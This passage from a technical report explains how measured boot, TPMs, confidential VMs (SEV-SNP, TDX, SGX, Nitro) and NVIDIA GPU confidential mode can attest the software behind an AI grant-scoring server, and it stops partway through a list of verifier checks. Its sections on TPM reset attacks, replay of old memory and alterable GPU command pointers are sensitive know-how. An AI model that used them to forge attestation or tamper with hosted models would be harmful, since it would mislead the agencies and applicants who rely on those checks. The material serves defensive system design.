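The expiry did not itself change PCR 7, because that register covers the contents of the certificate lists, which stay the same when a date passes. Computers with only the old certificates keep starting normally, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), but they can no longer receive new revocations or some fixes for early boot.

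Installing the 2023 replacement certificates changes PCR 7, possibly twice. The first change comes when the operator adds them to the lists. The second comes when the server starts using a shim signed under a 2023 certificate, because the firmware also measures the certificate that it used to approve the boot loader. The new shim will change PCR 4 as well.

Any key sealed to the old PCR 7 value then needs resealing. According to a reply on Microsoft's community forum, the update reseals such keys when it changes the certificates. This may not always work, since Lenovo lists BitLocker recovery prompts as a possible side effect, according to Notebookcheck. On a Linux server, the operator chooses which registers to use, so the agency would have to plan the resealing itself.

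The agency should work out the new PCR values on a test server and add them to its reference values before the hosting company installs the certificates. Once the change is complete, it should withdraw the old values. The hosting company can still install the certificates after the deadlines. By December 2026, a server whose PCR 7 still shows only the 2011 certificates deserves more suspicion than one whose value has changed, because it can't receive revocations for boot loaders with newly discovered flaws.

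### Stages missing from the record

A program that nobody measures leaves no mismatch. In the toy example, suppose the firmware starts the boot loader without measuring it. The register receives only 12 and 80 and ends on 6. The log contains the same two entries, so the replay also gives 6, and both entries match their reference values. Lacko and Švenda acknowledge this limit in their method, which can compare the log with what the TPM received but can't detect a component the system never measured.

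Such gaps are easy to create by accident. The firmware specification doesn't apply to operating systems, and a boot loader that doesn't use the TPM breaks the chain of measurements. Several of systemd's measuring services do nothing unless the server starts from a unified kernel image. When Lacko and Švenda tested Fedora 43 with such an image, the expected measurement of the disk encryption key didn't appear until they set an extra kernel option.

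The verifier therefore needs a list of required entries as well as a list of acceptable hashes. For the grant server, the required entries would include the boot loader, the kernel and the command line that leads to the model. If any of these is missing, the check should fail even if every hash in the log is acceptable.

### A measuring program that reports false values

Measured boot relies on each stage to measure the next one correctly. If a flaw in the first firmware code lets an intruder take control of it, the intruder can load an altered boot loader and send the TPM the approved hash. In the toy example, the register still goes through the expected values of 12, 68 and 81, the log agrees with the register, and every log entry matches an approved hash.

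A flaw in a later stage does less damage, but it can still falsify every measurement after it. For example, an intruder who exploits a bug in an approved copy of GRUB can make it report the approved kernel while loading another, and the TPM will already have GRUB's correct hash. The Trusted Computing Group's specification also warns that malicious code on a USB stick could run and then add entries that make it look as if it had failed to run, so a verifier shouldn't ignore devices that apparently didn't boot.

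The measurements may not reveal either attack. The verifier instead relies on the maker to announce a flaw in a particular version, then stops accepting that version's hash. This works only if the flawed version was measured accurately before the intruder exploited it. It won't expose a compromised root of trust, such as one that an attacker has replaced using a leaked firmware key.

### Attacks on a separate TPM chip

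Some TPMs are separate chips on the circuit board, and others are built into the processor or run as part of its firmware. A separate chip receives its measurements over a physical connection, which someone with access to the board could attack. The specification forbids resetting the TPM without resetting the whole machine, because a TPM that restarts alone accepts a new set of measurements from whatever software is already running.

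Werling and colleagues did this on a laptop and a desktop workstation. They started each machine with their own copy of Linux, reset only the TPM, and sent it the measurements that a normal Windows start would have produced. The TPM then released the BitLocker key. Each attack took less than ten minutes of physical access. The researcher Bernhard Kauer found the underlying weakness in an earlier generation of TPMs in 2004, and noted that it defeats remote attestation as well as sealing.

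Encrypting the connection stops an attacker from copying a key as it leaves the chip, but it doesn't stop the reset attack, because the attacker's own software can open a legitimate encrypted session. Werling and colleagues recommend requiring a PIN as well as the correct PCR values before the TPM releases a disk key. This suits a laptop better than an unattended server, where somebody would have to enter the PIN after every restart. The PIN also protects only the sealed key. The TPM would still sign the false PCR values, and a remote verifier would accept them.

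For new machines, they prefer TPMs inside the main processor or chipset, which have no exposed connection to attack. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since they tested two machines with the same model of TPM chip and note that some circuit boards may not allow a separate reset. Built-in TPMs have also had serious flaws. Other researchers broke AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing its power supply, which also defeated the PIN. Timing leaks during signing affected both Intel's firmware TPM and separate chips from STMicroelectronics until both companies issued updates. An attacker who recovers a TPM's signing key can sign any PCR values without changing the registers.

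A reset attack may leave a small trace because the TPM counts its resets. If the count has gone up by two since the last check but the hosting company reports only one restart, the agency has reason to ask why. But the company could hide the attack by reporting two restarts, and its staff are best placed to reach the chip.

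## Isolating the decision code from the host

Measured boot records each program as the grant server loads it, but not what happens to the program in memory afterwards. An ordinary hypervisor can read and write all the memory of the virtual machines it runs. An administrator at the hosting company could use it to change a line of the rubric or a few weights in memory while the scoring program is running. The server wouldn't load anything new, so no PCR would change, and the next attestation report would still match the baseline.

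### Taking the host out of the trusted computing base

A TEE closes this gap because the processor enforces limits that the host's software cannot remove. The processor encrypts protected data before it leaves the chip, so a host that reads the memory gets only ciphertext. Inside the chip, the processor needs the data unencrypted, so access rules have to protect it there. Intel's SGX relies on such rules even to keep protected programs apart, since it encrypts them all with the same key (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021, *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*).

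The host still starts the confidential VM and could start a different one, so the processor also records a launch measurement. The host still allocates memory, decides when the VM runs and carries its network traffic. For this, the VM marks some memory pages as shared, which lets the host read them. The software inside the VM, known as the *guest*, therefore has to encrypt anything sensitive before putting it there.

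The trusted computing base now consists of the processor, its maker's firmware and everything in the guest VM. The agency no longer has to trust the hosting company not to tamper with the scores, but it does have to trust AMD or Intel, and it becomes responsible for every program it puts in the VM.

### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's SEV, from 2016, encrypted a VM's memory. SEV-ES, from 2017, also encrypted the contents of the VM's processor registers whenever the hypervisor took control. According to AMD (2020), both assumed that the hypervisor was "benign but vulnerable". SEV-SNP, which AMD's server processors have supported since 2021, assumes that the hypervisor is malicious.

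The hardware generates a random encryption key for each VM and keeps it where software cannot read it. With encryption alone, a hypervisor could still tamper with data it can't read by overwriting a page with junk, restoring an old copy, or mapping one of the VM's addresses to the wrong page. SEV-SNP requires that a VM reading its private memory get either the value it last wrote there or an error.

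The *Reverse Map Table* enforces much of this. It has an entry for every 4,096-byte page of memory that VMs may use, which records the page's owner and the VM address where the page belongs. The processor checks the table on every write and blocks any write that doesn't come from the page's owner. The hypervisor can still read a VM's pages, but only as ciphertext.

The hypervisor also controls the tables that translate the VM's addresses into physical ones, so SEV-SNP needs a further check. Suppose the rubric is at the VM's address A, which leads to physical page X:

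1. While starting up, the guest validates address A, and the processor marks the entry for X as validated.
2. Later, the hypervisor assigns another page, Y, to the same address. The processor creates an entry for Y without the mark.
3. The hypervisor changes its translation tables so that A leads to Y.
4. The guest reads A. The processor finds that Y lacks the mark and raises an exception.

The guest has already validated A, so it can detect that the hypervisor is attacking it and shut down. This works only if the guest never validates the same address twice, so the protection depends partly on the guest's operating system.

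AMD gives the most sensitive jobs to a security co-processor, a small Arm processor on the same chip that has its own memory and runs firmware only AMD controls. *FABRICKED*, a paper by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde on a software attack against SEV-SNP, explains that the co-processor starts before the main processor cores. The co-processor also sets up the Reverse Map Table, creates the VMs and supplies their attestation reports.

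To start a VM, the hypervisor hands the co-processor the initial pages one by one. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives a slightly simplified rule for the launch measurement:

new launch measurement = H(old launch measurement || page || metadata)

The measurement follows the PCR rule, with each page and its metadata as the input. The metadata includes the page's type and address, so the host can't load the right pages in the wrong places without changing the measurement. The agency can also supply a signed block containing the measurement it expects, and the co-processor will refuse to finish the launch if the actual measurement differs.

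The initial pages start out unencrypted, so AMD warns against putting secrets in them. The agency would keep the rubric on an encrypted disk and send the VM the disk key after checking its attestation report.

### Intel TDX

Intel calls its confidential VM a *trust domain*. The *TDX module*, a program signed by Intel, manages these VMs in a special mode of the main processor rather than on a separate co-processor. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that the module "sits between the host and the guest". The hypervisor must call the module to create, run or delete a VM, and the module saves and clears the VM's registers before returning control to the hypervisor.

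Each trust domain has its own encryption key, and the processor blocks other software from using that key. Each 64-byte line of memory has an ownership mark. If the hypervisor tries to read a protected line, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

TDX also prevents the hypervisor from controlling how private addresses are translated. The module keeps *secure page tables* for these addresses in encrypted memory, while the hypervisor keeps its own tables for shared memory. Another table ensures that no physical page belongs to two trust domains or to two addresses in the same domain. The processor does not run code from shared memory, so the host can't send the scoring program new instructions through a network buffer.

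TDX has two ways of detecting altered memory. In *logical integrity* mode it relies on the ownership mark alone. In *cryptographic integrity* mode it also stores a 28-bit check value with each line, which catches some tampering that bypasses the access rules, such as flipping bits by reading neighbouring memory very rapidly. An Intel white paper gives the cryptographic mode as the default, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) gives the logical one. Each machine's certificates reflect its mode, so the agency can check which one is in use.

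Intel's module specification (2025) defines MRTD, the launch measurement in TDX, as a 48-byte SHA-384 hash that the module builds up as the hypervisor adds pages. The module always hashes a page's address, but it hashes the contents, 256 bytes at a time, only if the hypervisor requests it. If a dishonest host skips the contents of a page that the reference build measured, MRTD will not match the reference value. But the reference build also leaves the contents of some pages unmeasured because the guest should wipe them before use. The host can put anything in those pages without changing MRTD, so the agency has to be sure that the guest wipes them.

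Four more registers, the *runtime measurement registers* (RTMRs), record what the guest loads later. They start at zero, and the guest extends them by the same rule as PCRs, using SHA-384. By convention, RTMR 0 covers the virtual firmware's settings, RTMR 1 the boot loader, and RTMR 2 the kernel and applications. RTMR 3 is for special uses. Linux has exposed all four as files since version 6.16 (Linux kernel documentation, 2025), so a program in the guest can extend one by writing to a file.

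Some settings affect security without changing MRTD. The host chooses a trust domain's attributes when creating the domain, and one of them allows debugging, which lets the hypervisor read the domain's memory. The attestation report lists the attributes separately, so the verifier has to check them as well as the measurements. AMD's reports have a similar policy field.

### Process enclaves and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves

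SGX creates a protected region, called an *enclave*, inside a single program and prevents even the operating system from reading it. If the scoring program ran in an enclave, an intruder who took over the server's kernel still couldn't read the rubric from the enclave's memory. A confidential VM has a kernel inside the protected area, so an intruder who took over that kernel could read the rubric. Developers gave up some of SGX's advantage when they began putting whole containers into enclaves to avoid rewriting their software.

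Intel announced in 2021 that it would drop SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation processors, but it kept SGX on servers, where TDX still depends on it. A trust domain's report initially carries only an authentication code that the same machine can check, and an SGX enclave usually turns the report into a signed statement that outsiders can verify. A flaw in SGX could therefore undermine TDX's evidence. On some newer machines, a separate security engine can certify the signing key instead.

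*AWS Nitro Enclaves* are isolated virtual machines attached to a customer's ordinary cloud server, the parent instance. Their root of trust is Amazon's hypervisor, according to AWS documentation reproduced by Rust Digger, and Amazon's certificates authenticate the signature. The grant agency could use such an enclave to keep its own administrators, or an intruder on the parent instance, away from the scoring program. The enclave would do little to reassure an applicant who suspected Amazon, because Amazon both runs the host and vouches for the enclave.

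AWS lists six measurements for each enclave. Three cover the image file, the kernel with its start-up files, and the application. The other three identify the parent instance, the access role assigned to it, and the certificate that signed the image, according to Automata Network's *AWS Nitro Enclaves*. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) adds that Amazon supplies the kernel and the first program it starts in precompiled form, with no way to confirm that they match the published source code. The agency could check that an enclave had loaded Amazon's kernel without knowing exactly what was in it.

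| Design | What it measures | Whom the user has to trust | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | The VM's initial pages, with their addresses and types | AMD, for the chip and its firmware; whoever wrote the guest's software | Availability; many side channels; attacks on memory while the VM runs |
| Intel TDX | The VM's initial pages (MRTD); later software, if the guest extends the RTMRs | Intel, for the processor, TDX module and signing software; whoever wrote the guest's software | Availability; replay of old memory by physical means |
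| Intel SGX on servers | The enclave's initial code and data | Intel, for the processor and signing software; whoever wrote the enclave's software | Tampering with memory, or replay, by physical means |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The image, kernel and application; details of the parent instance and signer | Amazon, for the hypervisor, hardware and certificates; whoever wrote the enclave's software | Protection from Amazon itself |

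### From virtual firmware to the weights

A matching launch measurement may cover very little. When a confidential VM starts from a virtual disk, its initial memory often contains only the virtual firmware, and the firmware loads everything else later. To reach the grant agency's model, each layer has to measure or check the next:

1. The hardware or the TDX module measures the virtual firmware.
2. The firmware measures its settings and the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the kernel and its command line. These measurements go into runtime registers.
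3. The kernel checks the main disk against a root hash on the command line.
4. A service on that disk measures the scoring container and the settings file before it starts the container.
5. The kernel checks the weights against the root hash in the settings file as the inference engine reads them.

TDX provides the RTMRs for steps 2 and 4. SEV-SNP has no equivalent, so the guest usually needs a *virtual TPM*, a program that emulates a TPM chip. Powell describes how to link it to the hardware's evidence. The guest generates a key for the virtual TPM and puts the public key's hash in a 64-byte field that AMD's attestation report reserves for guest data. The verifier can then trace the virtual TPM's signature to a particular VM with a particular launch measurement. SEV-SNP can also divide a VM into four privilege levels, which lets the virtual TPM run isolated from the guest's main operating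 system.

If the hypervisor runs the virtual TPM, as it does for ordinary virtual machines, the host can forge any PCR value.

Tinfoil and Meta rely less on runtime registers because their launch measurement also covers the kernel and its command line. This simplifies verification, but every kernel update changes the launch measurement, so the agency has to publish a new reference value each time.

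The chain of measurements often doesn't reach the decision code because the verifier compares only the launch measurement. If that measurement covers just the firmware, the hosting company can run its own kernel with the approved firmware and still pass, without breaking any hardware protection.

Genuine firmware can also be unsuitable. A guide in the code repository of QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, describes a general-purpose build that works on AMD, Intel and unprotected machines. In the guide's threat model for this build, the "VMM is NOT out of TCB", meaning the hypervisor remains in the trusted computing base. MRTD would correctly identify this firmware, but the firmware may still accept harmful input from the host. The agency should find out which build its hosting company uses before approving the measurement.

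Further up, as with ordinary measured boot, the container and the weights drop out unless somebody adds steps 4 and 5.

### What AMD and Intel leave out

Neither AMD nor Intel promises that the VM will run. A malicious hypervisor, in AMD's words, "can always choose never to run some or all of a guest VM". An early TDX white paper from Intel states that preventing such denial of service "is not a security objective". The hosting company could therefore stop the grant server the night before a deadline. It couldn't forge a score that way, but the agency would need a rule for applications left without a score.

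AMD treats the guest as fully trusted and makes it responsible for protecting itself. If a malformed application exploits a bug in the inference engine, the attacker gets inside the protected area, and the launch measurement still matches. The host can also look for bugs in the guest. For example, the hypervisor normally reports the processor's capabilities to the guest, and if it understates the space needed to save the registers, the guest may set aside too little memory and overflow it. SEV-SNP can have the co-processor check this information and can limit the interrupts that the hypervisor sends, but both are optional features that the agency would have to turn on.

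Isolation also doesn't hide everything the guest does. AMD doesn't specifically prevent attacks that infer data from the guest's use of processor caches, or attempts to identify its software from memory access patterns. AMD reasons that a VM's data is usually more sensitive than its code, which is less convincing for a server whose rubric and model are both secret. Intel (2026) acknowledges that a TDX protection that stops untrusted software from interfering with cached data can make cache spying more precise. Both companies advise programmers to write sensitive code so that its memory accesses don't depend on secrets. This is practical for cryptographic libraries but probably not for a whole inference engine.

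AMD's model also counts every plug-in device as untrusted, including the GPU, which therefore needs protection of its own.

Both designs protect against someone who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere. AMD excludes attacks on the memory connection while the VM is running, which it describes as very complex. Intel promises only partial secrecy against physical attackers, because its encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. If the scoring program keeps writing scores from 0 to 100 to one place in memory, and the rest of that 16-byte block stays the same, only 101 ciphertexts are possible. Someone who watches the connection for long enough could work out which score each one stands for. Intel suggests mixing fresh random data into each write. AMD's 2020 design lets the hypervisor read ciphertext, so a similar attack there may not require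 opening the case.

Both companies have held to these limits when researchers reported physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no fix for one such attack because it falls outside the published threat model. Intel gave a similar reason for not assigning a public vulnerability number to an attack that used a device on the memory connection. The agency therefore can't expect updates to fix attacks that fall outside the manufacturer's threat model.

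### Old memory that passes as current

The first version of SGX did protect against one of these physical attacks. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the hardware, which treated everything outside the processor package as untrusted. It kept memory secret and detected changes, and it also guaranteed *freshness*, meaning that a program always read the latest version of its data.

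It did this by keeping a counter for each block of memory and increasing it at every write. If an attacker put back an old block, the counter no longer matched. The attacker might also put back the old counter, so a tree of further counters protected the first ones, much as dm-verity's tree protects a file. The top of the tree stayed inside the processor, where the attacker could not replace it.

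The tree added a lot of overhead. Early SGX could protect at most 128 to 256 megabytes, and the grant server's weights alone are about 60 times larger than that. According to Johnson and colleagues, each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight. Server SGX now supports 512 gigabytes per processor, which is 2,048 times as much as 256 megabytes, so the tree would need four more levels. The processor might have to fetch an entry from each of them whenever it read protected data from memory.

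Intel removed the tree instead. Johnson and colleagues report that both versions protect secrecy, integrity and freshness against software attacks, but the large-memory version, without the tree, doesn't protect integrity or freshness against hardware attacks. TDX and SEV-SNP also lack freshness against physical attackers. Even TDX's cryptographic mode doesn't provide it, because an attacker can put back an old line of memory with its old check value, and the two still match.

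Suppose the grant server's scoring program keeps the current application in a fixed area of memory. Someone with a device on the memory connection blocks the write that should replace one application with the next. The processor then decrypts the old text without error, and the model scores the first applicant's proposal under the second applicant's name. An attack this precise would be hard to carry out, but the encryption wouldn't reveal it and the launch measurement would still be correct. De Meulemeester and colleagues have built a device that drops writes in this way.

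As long as the access rules work, the hypervisor can't use software alone to make the guest accept an old copy of its memory. On SEV-SNP, the Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from writing the old copy back. On TDX, the ownership mark exposes the attempt when the guest next reads that line of memory.

Researchers are still trying to restore freshness for large memories. *SecScale* (2024) proposes letting the processor use data immediately and verify it afterwards, and replacing one large tree of counters with many separate groups of check values. It aims to protect against replay with only a modest slowdown.

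## Extending the check to the GPU

A confidential VM protects only its own memory. On the grant server, the GPU does nearly all the arithmetic behind a score. It has separate memory, and the weights must be unencrypted there while the model runs. With an ordinary GPU, the host can read and change that memory over PCIe, the connection between the processor and plug-in cards. An administrator at the hosting company could wait until the VM had checked and loaded the approved weights, then overwrite a few of them on the GPU, and the CPU's attestation report would still match the baseline.

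The host could also alter data on its way to the GPU or install different firmware on the card. The GPU therefore needs its own protection and attestation report.

### Built-in protection or a bridge

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) compares two ways of bringing a GPU or other AI accelerator into the protected area. One is to build the protection into the accelerator, which then decrypts data itself, keeps the data in private memory, switches off its debugging features and produces its own attestation report.

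Built-in protection has two variants. In the stricter one, only the accelerator holds the decryption key, and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. This leaves less software to trust, but it doesn't suit the grant server, because programs on the CPU must read the applicant's text to split it into tokens and combine it with the rubric. In the other variant, a TEE on the CPU and a TEE on the accelerator exchange data over an encrypted channel.

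The alternative is to attach an accelerator without these features to the CPU's TEE, either by letting only the TEE reach it or by treating the whole VM and its accelerator as one TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is "not airtight", because data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. The hypervisor may also have to enforce the arrangement, and in the example the hosting company controls the hypervisor.

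NVIDIA builds protection into the GPU itself, so the system has two TEEs, one on the CPU and one on the GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs can use confidential mode only alongside a CPU that supports confidential VMs. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential servers, treats the CPU as the starting point for trust in both TEEs.

### From power-on to an encrypted session

NVIDIA's published overviews of its design omit much of the detail. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed missing details using an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by the closed ones, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

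The design assumes that an attacker controls the host, can read and alter PCIe traffic, and can try to install other firmware on the GPU. It doesn't cover denial of service or sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside. Start-up goes roughly like this:

1. The operator switches on confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU next resets.
2. A small security processor on the GPU starts from read-only code, which checks NVIDIA's signature on the processor's firmware. On some boards a separate chip checks it too.
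3. NVIDIA's driver, running in the confidential VM, supplies firmware for the *GPU System Processor*, which manages the GPU. The GPU checks the signatures on this firmware before running it.
4. The driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. They derive 44 keys from it, each for a particular kind of traffic.
5. A verifier checks the GPU's attestation report. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the GPU can run ordinary programs only after it passes.

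In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a *compute protected region*. A firewall blocks the host from reading or writing this region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. The weights and the applicant's text are unencrypted inside the region, so their protection depends on the firewall.

The GPU can't read the VM's private memory either. To send an application to the GPU, the driver encrypts it and puts it in memory that the host can see, known as a *bounce buffer*. The GPU copies the ciphertext into the protected region, checks it and decrypts it there. The encryption adds a tag that exposes any alteration. Both ends also count the messages, so a replayed message fails the check. This protects the PCIe link from replay by physical attackers, which TDX and SEV-SNP don't do for memory.

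### The GPU's attestation report

NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports, so different firmware should produce a different signing key.

The verifier then makes these checks, as Gu and colleagues describe them:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from the signing key through the individual GPU, the factory process and the GPU model to NVIDIA's root certificate.
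2. It replaces the root certificate it received with its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one.
3. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature. The report has 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or its configuration.
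5. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's *reference integrity manifests* for them. These are signed lists of the allowed measurements.
6. It compares every record with the allowed values and rejects the GPU if any of them differs.

As with a CPU report, the verifier supplies a fresh random number, which the GPU includes in its signed report. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for confidential AI, uses this procedure to confirm that a GPU is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper model running in confidential mode.

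NVIDIA makes the GPU, writes its firmware, certifies its key and publishes the reference values. The grant agency can therefore confirm that the firmware is NVIDIA's, but it can't rebuild it from source as it can with Tinfoil's VM image. The agency's baseline should exclude NVIDIA's developer mode, which keeps the encryption on but re-enables performance counters that could reveal what the GPU is doing.

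A valid GPU report is of little use without a trustworthy CPU report, because software in the VM collects the GPU's evidence and decides whether to accept the GPU. A tampered VM could ignore a failed GPU check. An attacker with a stolen CPU signing key could also forge the CPU report and present it with a genuine GPU report from another machine. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a remote service that checks both reports before the VM receives any secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model.

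### Where the hash of the weights comes from

The 64 records cover the GPU's firmware and configuration but not the model, so the GPU's measurements would still match if someone loaded last year's model. NVIDIA's manifests couldn't list the grant agency's private fine-tuned weights anyway. The records also don't cover the programs that the inference engine sends to the GPU to do the model's arithmetic. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that they don't show where the machine is, which could matter if the agency's contract requires the data to stay in one country.

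The hash of the weights has to come from measured code in the confidential VM. Tinfoil already meets this requirement with its chain from the launch measurement to the weights' root hash, and the GPU adds two links to that chain. NVIDIA's driver, which is part of the measured VM, encrypts the checked weights and sends them to the GPU. The GPU's report identifies the firmware that receives them and shows that the protected region is in use.

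If the VM's software doesn't check the weights, both hardware reports can pass while the server runs the wrong model. This could easily happen with the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, because the measured program is a general-purpose loader that can run many models, and its hash stays the same when the model changes.

Even when everything matches, neither report would reveal bit flips in GPU memory after the weights have loaded.

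### What researchers found on an H100

To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acts like a hostile administrator and tries to read every control register. It covered the 16-megabyte register space 4 bytes at a time, making about 4.2 million read attempts.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
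| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the firewall hides most registers, although a zero doesn't show whether a register is protected or never existed. The scan only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host could still write to.

The researchers then examined six routes by which data travels between the VM and the GPU:

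| Route | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Encrypted contents, but readable and alterable metadata |
| Memory transfers through that processor | No flaw in the encryption; timing may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents; the host can see when a new fault arrives |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU programs | Signed set-up commands, but unprotected queue pointers |
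| Wiping of GPU memory | Signed commands, but an unprotected signal that the wipe has finished |
| CUDA, the software that runs models on the GPU | Unknown, because the main components are closed |

The metadata on the first route includes two pointers that mark the next command to read and the next place to write. A host that changes them might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, even though it can't read or forge the commands. The host can find the pointers easily because they lie in a region whose address table begins with the table's own address, so an attacker can search memory for a page that begins with its own address.

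This does not amount to an attack on the grant scores. The commands on this route manage the GPU, and the researchers describe a possible partial loss of integrity but do not report a changed model output. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the metadata as well as the commands.

### What NVIDIA has not documented

Outsiders don't know what the 1,042 exposed fields do because NVIDIA has not published a specification for its control registers. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain why these fields need to stay visible.

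Outsiders also have to infer much of the design, including part of the start-up sequence. The GPU System Processor apparently starts another security processor, called SEC2, but this happens inside the GPU, where nobody outside NVIDIA can observe it. NVIDIA's accounts also differ on which processor produces the attestation report. According to a conference talk, it is the processor that starts first, but according to the patents, it is SEC2. The difference matters little for security as long as both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

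For the grant server, the most serious gap is CUDA. The scoring model's weights, inputs and instructions all reach the GPU through CUDA, and NVIDIA keeps both the runtime and its driver closed source. The researchers could see which encryption keys this software requested and intercept its calls to an open-source encryption library, but they couldn't confirm that it protected everything it sent. Their account of this route is therefore partly what they call "reasoned speculation".

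### Several GPUs and newer generations

The agency's model takes up roughly 16 gigabytes, so it fits easily on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model too large for one GPU is split across several, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On Hopper servers, a confidential VM can use several GPUs only by taking all eight, and the traffic between them is unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this traffic and lets different VMs use different groups of GPUs in the same server.

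The host still runs the program that sets up the switches between the GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, point out that a customer can't verify this program or the routes it has set. A customer who uses a single GPU over PCIe doesn't have this problem, so the agency has a security reason to prefer a model that fits on one GPU.

It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 doesn't and that its successor does. Yin and Wang describe the memory as firewalled instead of encrypted, but their source is Gu and colleagues, who tested only an H100. The agency would be safer assuming the firewall is the memory's only protection.

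Newer hardware should eventually remove the need for bounce buffers. Under a standard called TDISP, a GPU that has passed its checks can read the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted link. This needs support from the CPU, the GPU and their software, and Linux added the first parts of that support in version 6.19. Direct access would be faster, but a flawed GPU could then do more harm to the VM.

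### The cost in speed

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and commands to and from the GPU, and between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs run with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential AI services, so they have an interest in showing a small slowdown.

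| Job | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| 72-billion-parameter model, one GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| 229-billion-parameter model, four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

For the models that generate text, the figures show lost output per second. For training, they show how much longer each step took.

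The 8-billion-parameter model is the closest match to the grant server. Its software normally fetches each new piece of text from the GPU while the GPU works on the next. In confidential mode the software has to wait for each transfer to finish, and at the heaviest load tested, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. A patch that moves the waiting to a separate thread fixes most of this. The 72-billion-parameter model ran with the patch, and its largest loss was 6.5%, with inputs of 4,096 tokens. Grant proposals are long, so the agency should test with real proposals before relying on the 1% figure.

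Asad and Grunseid trace much of the remaining slowdown to *submissions*, the separate instructions that tell the GPU to start a piece of work. They measured about 12 extra microseconds for each one. They also wrote a small test program that imitates a model producing text, with about 181 submissions in each step. With protection on, a step took 6,358 microseconds instead of 2,644, or about 3.7 milliseconds longer. At 12 microseconds each, the 181 submissions account for only 2.2 milliseconds of that increase, and the paper doesn't explain the other 1.5.

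In a second run of the test, the program bundled the whole step into one submission, and protection added only 89 microseconds. Nearly all the unexplained time must therefore also come from sending the work in separate pieces, which puts the added time at about 20 microseconds per submission instead of 12. That is plausible, since Asad and Grunseid call 12 a minimum and measured 31 on a group of eight GPUs, but they don't show why the figure would be higher in this test.

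The difference weakens the paper's claim that the test predicts a real server's slowdown almost exactly. Protection added 2.28 milliseconds per step on that server, which the paper attributes to about 185 submissions at 12 microseconds each. At 20 microseconds each, only about 114 submissions would add the same delay.

Yin and Wang, who work for another vendor, Phala, instead attribute the slowdown to small copies to the GPU. They found that protection cut output by 13–27% on a newer B300 GPU with default settings. In one test, 1,138 of these copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost, and separate submissions made no noticeable difference. Changing one scheduling setting brought the protected server within about 1% of an unprotected server with the same setting. It was still 9% slower than an unprotected server with the usual setting, which is the fairer comparison for someone deciding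 whether to turn protection on.

NVIDIA reports losses of 1–7.5% in its own B300 tests and considers submissions the larger factor in many cases. All these figures come from companies that sell the technology or services based on it. The companies agree that a well-configured server loses a few percent, and that sending less data in fewer, larger pieces helps, whichever explanation is right.

A loss of a third would give the hosting company or the agency a strong reason to switch off confidential mode. The GPU's attestation report would reveal the switch, but it is better to remove the reason for it by patching the software. The patches change the inference engine and therefore its hash, so the agency should choose and test the patched version before approving the baseline.

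## Checking the evidence from a distance

The grant server's processor and GPU can each sign a report, but the reports have no effect until someone outside the hosting company checks them. Most of the checks are simple comparisons. Real verifiers have failed by skipping one or by trusting a value an attacker could choose.

### The order of the checks

For a server with an AMD processor, the verifier goes through these steps:

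1. It sends a new random number, called a *nonce*, which the processor includes in the signed report. Without a nonce, an attacker can change the software and replay a report saved beforehand.
2. It receives the report and follows the certificates from the chip's signing key up to AMD's root key, using its own copy of the root key. If it skips this, anyone can create a key and sign a report containing the approved measurements.
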